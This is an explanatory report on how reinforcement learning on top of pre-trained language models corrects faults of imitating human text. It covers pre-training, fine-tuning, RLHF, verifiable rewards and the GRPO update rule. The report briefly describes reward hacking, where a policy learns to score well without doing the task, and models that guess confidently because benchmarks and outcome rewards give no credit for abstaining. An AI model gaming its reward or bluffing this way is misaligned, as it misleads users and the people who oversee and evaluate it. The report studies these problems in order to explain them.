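# Reinforcement Learning on Top of Pre-trained Language Models: What It Corrects and How Far It Scales

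## What happens in pre-training and in reinforcement learning?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Later they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For several years reinforcement learning was a brief finishing step. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that it now uses more computing than pre-training. The argument for using so much computing on it is that predicting human text leaves a model with faults that only practice with feedback can repair.

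### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Pre-training runs the same machinery over text that already exists. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose a sentence runs "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. The penalties for a text of *T* tokens add up to the cross-entropy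 loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position *t*, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. After each batch of text, the program shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. As Lambert explains in *Course Prereqs*, this is ordinary supervised learning with the next token as the label. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so a training run can use trillions of tokens. But the formula has no term for truth or usefulness. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows a given passage in the data.

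The result is a base model, which continues text. To get it to do a task, a user has to write an opening that the completed task would naturally follow. For example, given two short stories about frogs, the model may write a third. A plain request often fails. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes this partly to the training objective, because GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, had learned to predict the next word of internet text rather than to carry out tasks. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That is a reasonable continuation, since the original request could well come from a list of exercises.

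Careful prompting narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a competition in which two of them each spent an hour looking for the best preface to a request to GPT-3. Human raters still preferred a further-trained version of the same size to GPT-3 with a preface in about 71% of comparisons.

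### Selected text and chosen answers

Developers now usually follow the main pre-training run with a stage called mid-training. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller, selected body of text, often mathematics, code and worked reasoning. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the purpose is to strengthen chosen abilities while keeping the model's general competence. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was pre-trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 100 billion, roughly a sixtieth as many. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, enabled it to handle longer documents.

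People use the term "mid-training" loosely. It reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025), and it has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pre-training and post-training that uses less data than the phase before it and more than the phase after. (Post-training is everything done to a base model to make it useful.) Under that definition, mid-training data often includes text in the form of instructions and answers. Lambert, by contrast, places mid-training before any instruction data. The disagreement matters in practice because one laboratory's "base model" may already have been trained on many worked solutions that another laboratory would have held back.

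Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer requests. The training examples are pairs of a request and a good response, and the loss is again cross-entropy. The main technical change is a mask that excludes the request's tokens from the loss, so that they serve only as context. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues did this with about 13,000 prompts and responses that contractors had written. Two years later the open recipe Tülu 3 used about a million examples, mostly synthetic text from stronger models such as GPT-4o, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training one model to reproduce the outputs or token probabilities of another is called distillation.

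### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. Its terms come from the study of agents that learn by trial and error. Lambert introduces them with a thermostat that starts by switching a heater on and off at random and gradually learns a sensible rule. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Unlike the thermostat, the model starts with behaviour it has already learned in pre-training and the stages after it.

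A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. It includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it answers, any calls to tools such as a code interpreter, and the final answer. A verifier, which may be a short program, a suite of software tests or a judging model, then assigns the reward. A reward based only on the final result is called an outcome reward. An environment consists of the task, its tools, its starting state and its verifier.

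In a small example from Lambert's *Lecture 5*, the model is given the problem of finding the sum of all primes below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the rollout and compares it with 77, and a match gets a reward of 1. If the model produces eight rollouts and three of them end in 77, a typical update makes the tokens of those three more probable and the tokens of the other five less probable. Nothing in the process shows the model how to find primes or add them, and a rollout that contains a mistake but reaches 77 by luck gets the same reward as a flawless one.

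Such a reward is a thin signal compared with pre-training. A single number arrives at the end of a response that may run to thousands of tokens, and no position in the response has a correct next token to compare with. So the training process cannot simply minimise a cross-entropy loss. It has to maximise the average reward over the model's own rollouts:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

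In this formula *x* is the task, *y* is a rollout, *R* is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over rollouts from that policy. The important difference from the first formula, the cross-entropy loss, is that the model generates *y* itself, whereas the tokens $x_t$ come from a corpus that existed before training began. Reinforcement learning therefore raises the probability of the model's own attempts that scored well, while pre-training, mid-training and SFT in its usual form raise the probability of texts that somebody else wrote.

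The training material therefore changes with the model, since a better policy produces different attempts. Learning is on-policy when the attempts come from the current model and off-policy when they come from another source or an older version. (The RLHF Book's *Definitions*, a glossary to Lambert's textbook, also records a looser sense of "on-policy" that covers text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model.) The measure of success changes too. Full reward depends on whether the answer is right, however unlike human writing the solution is, so a fluent imitation of a textbook proof earns nothing if its answer is wrong.

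### From InstructGPT to the pipeline of 2026

Researchers had already used human feedback as a reward for simulated robots, Atari games and text summarisation when Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a broad range of requests. They trained their model, InstructGPT, in three steps that set the pattern for the next two years. First, about 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. This second network takes a prompt and a response and returns a number; the difference between the numbers for two responses represents the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. Third, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000 without human answers, and a reinforcement learning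 algorithm called PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trained it to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains all the information needed. OpenAI nonetheless described the procedure as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the extra training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training.

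OpenAI's o1, released in an early version on 12 September 2024, made that reasoning harder to apply. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two plots of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. In one, accuracy rises smoothly as OpenAI uses more computing for reinforcement learning. In the other, it rises with the time the finished model takes for its chain of thought. Both plots use a logarithmic scale, so each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computing used by the same factor.

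On the 2024 exams, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with a single attempt at each. Researchers call this measure pass@1; pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some natural language tasks.

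OpenAI did not publish the training recipe, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each rollout against other rollouts for the same task. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and on the format of the response. The resulting model, R1-Zero, developed long chains of thought and became far better at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese midway.

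DeepSeek therefore brought SFT back for the full R1 model. It trained the model with SFT on a few thousand readable examples, then with reinforcement learning, then with SFT again, and finally with a second round of reinforcement learning for general use. The second round of SFT still trained the model to imitate text, but some of that text was selected from the model's own outputs after the first round of reinforcement learning.

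In Lambert's account, the usual pipeline at the end of 2026 has three stages. Pre-training on web text gives the model its foundation of knowledge. A middle stage, in which mid-training gradually blends into SFT, adds the best available text and many worked chains of thought to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then trains the model in roughly a million environments, many of which require it to act as an agent over a long series of steps. Lambert doubts that any "true base model", one with almost no exposure to written-out reasoning, still exists.

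Recipes for the final stage began to fragment this year, according to Lambert (2026) in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning in a single field, and then distil them into one model. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4.

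### Learned rewards and checkable rewards

InstructGPT and R1-Zero both learned from scores on their own outputs, but the scores came from different sources. Training against a model of human preference is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a variant that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Lambert illustrates the difference with two requests. Scoring an explanation of opportunity cost takes judgement, because one explanation can be clearer or more complete than another. Scoring a function that should return the tenth Fibonacci number only requires checking whether it returns 55.

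Human judgement is a noisy training target. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the preferences of contractors outside their training group about 70% of the time. A policy trained for a long time against such a reward model can learn to score well without doing what the task was meant to require, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI cited this risk as a reason not to use learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks. The last round of R1's training did use preference rewards for general requests, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

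Few developers separate the two kinds of reward in practice. Lambert calls the clean distinction a teaching device, and current training mixes exact checks with judging models and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good response. From here on, this report focuses mainly on rewards that a program can check, because they led to o1's successors and the large training runs of 2025 and 2026. These rewards don't cover every kind of task. About 57% of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and most such requests have no correct answer to check against.

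## What does training on human text leave wrong?

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report on the company's first reasoning model, says that pre-training and mid-training give a model broad knowledge and skill at prediction, but do not determine "how the model should behave", "solve long-horizon tasks", or spend computation while it answers. Advocates of reinforcement learning usually argue that, besides leaving these gaps, imitating people trains some faults into a model. They make six claims, which people often treat as one, although the mechanisms differ and some of the claims have much better evidence than others.

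### The target is what people write

Suppose that 30% of the documents that answer some question give the right answer and 70% repeat a common error. Let *p* be the probability that a model gives to the right answer, with the rest going to the error. Its average cross-entropy loss on those documents is

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -0.3\ln p - 0.7\ln(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest at *p* = 0.3, where it is 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be slightly higher, 0.63, for a model that was right 40% of the time, and 3.23 for one that was right 99% of the time. So if a model became more accurate than its sources, further pre-training on them would reduce its accuracy again. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the error, the expected reward is *p*, which is highest when the model is always right.

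More documents of the same kind only make the estimate of 30% more precise. Always choosing the likeliest answer makes matters worse, because the likeliest answer is the error. (With the proportions reversed, it would give the right answer every time.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe this problem as "garbage in, garbage out". They cite several experiments in which language models repeated errors from their training data, but they do not analyze the effect formally because they consider it self-evident. They also note that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

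The 30/70 example is weak because it treats documents as interchangeable. A model predicts each token from everything before it, and a few lines are enough to distinguish a textbook chapter from a careless forum post. If textbooks give the right answer 95% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model is right 95% of the time after an opening that resembles a textbook. A good prompt can therefore make the right answer more likely, and so can careful selection of text for mid-training. Neither helps where the good sources share the error, or where nobody has written the answer down. Reinforcement learning also depends on someone supplying a verifier that has the right answer. If the answer key contains the common error, the expected reward is highest when the model gives that wrong answer every time.

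### Text leaves out most of the thinking

A published proof shows the route that worked and rarely includes the author's abandoned attempts or scratch calculations. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that the reasoning behind a text is usually not explicit in pre-training data, and uses a model to fill it in. Given the start of a passage and its continuation, the model writes the background knowledge and step-by-step derivation that connect them, and training then uses the expanded text. Without such additions, a model gets a lot of practice at producing the next line of a finished argument but little at noticing that a line is wrong and going back.

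*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models respond to errors in their own earlier output with how they respond to errors from outside. Most models corrected the outside errors more reliably. They also produced more correction markers, words such as "But" and "However" that tend to introduce a correction, in response to outside errors. The increase was about 180% on a set of grade-school mathematics problems and about 74% on a second set of mathematics problems. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training data, which contains few examples of a writer correcting a mistake.

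The same experiments count against the stronger claim that human text doesn't teach models to check their answers at all. When the researchers inserted a correction marker after the mistake in a model's answer, models began to correct errors that they had otherwise let stand. *Self-Correction Bench* concludes that the models already had the knowledge to catch these errors but failed to activate the ability. They must therefore have learned to check during earlier training, but that training does little to make a model start checking in the middle of its own answer.

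### The model never practises on its own mistakes

In pre-training, the model predicts each token from human-written text. If it gives the true next token a low probability, the error doesn't carry forward, because the next prediction still starts from the true token. When the trained model generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier tokens, including any wrong ones. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The problem is older than language models. A self-driving car trained on recordings of a good driver can drift slowly off the road, because the recordings seldom show how to get back from the verge.

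Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, over a task of *T* steps. If each mistake had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be ε*T*. But a first mistake may take the imitator to a situation the expert never met, where its training gives no guidance, and in the worst case it then errs at every remaining step. The first mistake can come at any of *T* steps and can spoil up to *T* steps, which gives

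$$\text{expected mistakes} \leq \varepsilon T^2$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step and 100 steps, a model would average 0.1 mistakes per attempt if mistakes had no knock-on effects, while the bound allows up to 10. Doubling the length of the task doubles that average and quadruples the bound.

A more familiar illustration uses a milder assumption. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the task, it completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*, given a reliability of *p* per step:

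$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, so small gains in reliability make much longer tasks feasible. This arithmetic is not specific to imitation, since any system that errs on 1% of steps and cannot recover will finish 37% of 100-step tasks, however it was trained. To blame human text, one has to show that errors make further errors more likely.

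The worst case, in which the imitator's shortfall grows with the square of the task's length, is less general than it looks. The classic analysis counts the steps on which the imitator disagrees with the expert. Cross-entropy loss instead adds up the log probabilities of the tokens. That sum is the log probability of the whole text, so minimising the loss fits the distribution of entire sequences. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that with this loss, the shortfall depends on the number of example sequences but does not grow with their length, provided that the class of models includes one that copies the expert exactly, the model uses the same parameters at every step, and the total reward for a task has a fixed ceiling. If each step adds its own reward, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall grows in proportion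 to the length, but not to its square. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As they lengthened the tasks, the shortfall stayed level for the robot and shrank slightly in the Atari game. Small experiments on text generation gave more mixed results but mostly agreed.

The earlier result assumes that some model in the class matches the text distribution exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They say it likely fails for language modelling, because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the distribution of all text on the internet. Next-token prediction can then settle on a model whose error grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, even when the same class contains a much better model. They prove that every objective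 that adds up token-by-token losses has this weakness in the worst case. A different kind of estimator avoids it in principle but takes an impractical amount of computing. The proofs show that bad cases exist, but they don't estimate how much the problem affects real language models.

Sinha and colleagues tested how reliably models carry out a simple task over many turns. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by the fifteenth, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs.

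The researchers then edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but a history full of errors still made them less accurate. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of models and found that they could reliably keep a counter that rises by one each turn where they had failed to keep the running total.

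Earlier errors did make later errors more likely in these models, and increasing model size did not fix this. But when Qwen3 models had been trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the text before them towards succeeding at the task. They also offer a second explanation, based on the fact that the thinking models worked out each turn afresh without referring to their earlier answers. Ordinary models also improved when the researchers deleted the earlier turns, which fits this explanation. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

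### Imitating facts can teach a model to guess

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning teaches models to make things up. In his example, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, a fine-tuning set asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and gives the answer "Solo". This trains the model to state a fact it has stored if the pre-training text mentioned the film, but to make up a confident answer if it didn't. The contractor who writes the example can't tell which will happen. Conversely, giving "I don't know" as the answer to a question the model could have answered trains it to withhold information it has stored.

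Yoav Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) sets out the argument at greater length. It covers only questions that a model must answer from memory, not creative writing or tasks where the prompt supplies the source text. Memorising a single answer, such as that the film was *Solo*, does no harm, but a model that generalises from such training learns to answer whether or not it has stored the fact. Under reinforcement learning, made-up answers are mostly wrong and score badly, so the model eventually learns to answer from stored facts or abstain instead. Many developers at the time were training small models on ChatGPT's outputs. Goldberg concluded that this would encourage those models to invent answers, because they had stored different facts from OpenAI's.

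A reader replied that the InstructGPT results seemed to show the opposite, because the fine-tuned model made up facts less often than the version that also had reinforcement learning. Another reader answered that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. OpenAI also measured this on tasks whose prompts contain the facts, which weakens the objection because Goldberg's argument does not cover such tasks. In a more relevant 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, which Kalai and colleagues summarise, fine-tuning a model on facts new to it lowered its rate of hallucination (confident, plausible falsehood) at first and raised it later. Schulman's account fits the later rise better than the initial fall.

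Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of hallucination to pre-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen. To estimate how much is missing from the data, they use the share of observations that occur exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should be wrong about at least roughly 20% of birthdays, even if every statement in the text is true.

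Their general result compares producing statements with judging them:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's outputs that are false. On the right, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate from using the model's own probabilities to classify statements as valid or invalid, in a test with equal numbers of each. The next term is the number of plausible valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. It is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data.

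Pre-training keeps δ, the model's miscalibration, small because training tends to scale the model's probabilities up or down when that would lower the loss. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning. A base model with a good loss therefore has to make errors about facts of this sort. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless at predicting text.

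The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, which the 30/70 example contradicts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the 2025 work builds, defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could have produced. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it said something absent from Wikipedia, even something true. The 2025 version defines errors separately from the documents, but it still explains much less about why a model repeats popular mistakes than about why it invents facts.

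Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination survives post-training because of how models are evaluated. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best. When abstaining earns nothing, a model with a 20% chance of being right still earns 0.2 points on average by guessing, so developers who optimise for the score end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the same guess loses 0.6 points on average.

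Their criticism also applies to reinforcement learning, which matters for the argument that such training corrects the errors left by imitation. An outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else is the same scoring rule those benchmarks use. Training on it favours guessing over admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Goldberg had already suggested rewarding abstention less than a right answer but more than a wrong one, and warned that the values would be hard to set. Schulman saw a related difficulty in RLHF, because a reward model trained on rankings gives little indication of how wrong the worse answer is.

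### The model's own output can pass for evidence

People's writing depends partly on things the text doesn't show. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a puzzle to explain why this causes trouble for an imitator. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert was told. In every record, the opened box contains the prize.

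Call the prize's location θ and the choice of box *a*. When the model watches the expert open box 1, it is correct to infer that the prize is there, so $P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = 1$. Now let the model choose. It has no information and picks box 1 at random, but its learned probabilities treat that choice just as they treated the expert's, and it predicts the prize with certainty. The true chance is one half. The correct calculation treats the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(*a*), which says nothing about where the prize was beforehand:

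$$P(\theta = 1 \mid \text{do}(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake self-delusion and simulated it over repeated choices on a five-armed slot machine. One arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert chose the best arm 60% of the time. In two of three sample runs, an imitator that treated its own past choices as evidence settled mostly on a bad arm. An imitator that treated those choices as interventions tried more arms and was mainly choosing the best one by the end of all three runs.

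*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same thing could happen in a language model. Someone asks the model who wrote a research paper, and the model, which has no good information, guesses "Maxwell". When it predicts the next token, its context contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. In human text, such a statement usually comes from someone who has seen the paper, so the model continues as though Maxwell were the author and adds details to match.

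This fault is different from exposure bias. An imitator that predicted the expert's choices perfectly would have little trouble with unfamiliar situations, but it would still draw the wrong inference from its own choice of box. Ortega and colleagues point out that no amount of data or model capacity would fix this. Douglas and colleagues add a second fault that would remain even with perfect prediction. In a three-round game, a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most players who started with a diamond later picked a heart and lost. A model trained on these games and asked to play like a winner will therefore usually start with a heart, even though it would have picked diamonds in the other two rounds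 and won if it had started with a diamond.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their results removes both faults in the limit, because the data then show what follows from the model's choices instead of the expert's. Both faults also shrank when they retrained small transformers this way on simple games. How much the faults affect large language models is harder to judge. According to Ortega and colleagues, the effect is negligible when the visible text already reveals the hidden information, as it would if the prompt included the paper's title page. Neither group measured what share of a large model's false statements comes from this mechanism rather than from ordinary guessing.

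### Human examples suit human abilities

The last claim would apply even if the human examples were flawless. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Jason Wei argues that a model has different strengths from people, and that the best way to use the model's strengths is to let it learn only from its own attempts. His evidence is that reinforcement learning trains models to solve math word problems better than fine-tuning on human-written solutions does. He calls this well accepted but gives no figures.

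Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. A person can see at a glance that the answer is one, so hardly anyone would write out the count. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out, checks each letter in turn and gets the right answer. That tedious procedure is a good solution for a model, but an expert writing example answers would probably have left it out.

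Sinha and colleagues found something similar in longer sums. When DeepSeek-V3 had to answer directly, it could not reliably complete even four steps of their addition task in one turn, whereas R1 completed more than 100. Human solutions that leave out steps readers can do in their heads may therefore omit steps the model needs to write down.

It is less clear that this mismatch makes imitation a poor training method in general. Goldberg considered a related argument, that training a model to copy one person's wording penalises equally good answers that might be easier for it to learn. He was not persuaded, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works very well in practice. Wei himself recommends starting with imitation, since a model that never succeeds has no successful attempts to learn from. The examples also don't have to come from people. In R1's second round of SFT, some came from the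 model itself.

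## How does a reward for the final result change a model?

Practice can correct the faults of imitation only if training can use a score to change the model's parameters. Pre-training does this directly, because a program can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the cross-entropy loss. That calculation does not work for a verifier's score, so reinforcement learning uses the score to change how likely the model is to produce each rollout.

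### One update, step by step

The average reward is a sum over every rollout the model could produce, with each reward multiplied by the probability of its rollout. A change in the parameters alters the probabilities but not the rewards. The log probability of a rollout is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient (the direction in which the average reward rises fastest) works out as

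$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the policy gradient. Here $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and *T* is the length of the rollout. $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely. The advantage, *A*, determines how strongly the update changes the token's probability and whether it raises or lowers it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic version, REINFORCE, in which *A* can simply be the reward. An update therefore resembles supervised fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, except that each attempt has a weight, which can be negative.

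With rewards of 1 and 0, the raw reward would give every wrong attempt a weight of zero. Most methods subtract a baseline first, so that an attempt counts as good only if it did better than expected. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one, so subtracting the same amount from each token's weight changes the gradient by zero on average. A good baseline also makes a gradient estimate from a few rollouts much less noisy.

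GRPO gets its baseline from the other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO computes the advantage of attempt *i* as

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

where *G* is the size of the group. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The training program adds up the resulting pushes over many problems before it changes the model, and then the model makes new attempts.

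If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Such a group takes as much compute to generate as any other but doesn't change the model. Learning from hard problems therefore takes a lot of compute. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have only an 8% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.99⁸). With 128 attempts, the chance is 72%.

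### The ratio and the clip

Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often produce a large batch and make several updates with it. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO takes its correction for this from PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. In its usual token-by-token form, the objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1 + \cdots + S_G}{G}\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad S_i = \frac{m_{i,1} + \cdots + m_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}$$

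$$m_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

The average 𝔼 is over problems *x* and groups of *G* rollouts produced by the older model $\pi_{\text{old}}$. Rollout $y_i$ has $|y_i|$ tokens, and $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position *t*. That token contributes $m_{i,t}$ to the objective, and $S_i$ is the average contribution of the tokens in the rollout. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is that token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. At the first update, the ratio is 1 for every token, and the gradient is the same policy gradient as before, apart from the division by length.

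The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. If a token in a correct attempt started with a probability of 50%, it stops contributing to the gradient once updates have raised that probability to 60%, because the ratio has reached 1.2. A token in a wrong attempt that also started at 50% stops contributing once its probability has fallen to 40%. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping only stops changes in the intended direction. If the probability of the token from the correct attempt has dropped below 40%, the gradient still pushes it back up.

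In the last term, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets how strongly that change is penalized. Liu and colleagues leave this term out. The term keeps the model's outputs close to those that a learned reward model can judge reliably, but a rule that checks an answer does not become less reliable as the model changes.

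Liu and colleagues also object to two of the divisions in GRPO. Dividing by $|y_i|$ spreads an attempt's weight over its tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore favours long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the right ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), drops both divisions. When they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, standard GRPO kept making responses longer after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers, with similar accuracy.

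### Every token gets the same score

GRPO doesn't identify which step made an attempt succeed. In the example, every token of a correct attempt gets +1.73, including those in any mistake the model later corrected. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions deserve the reward.

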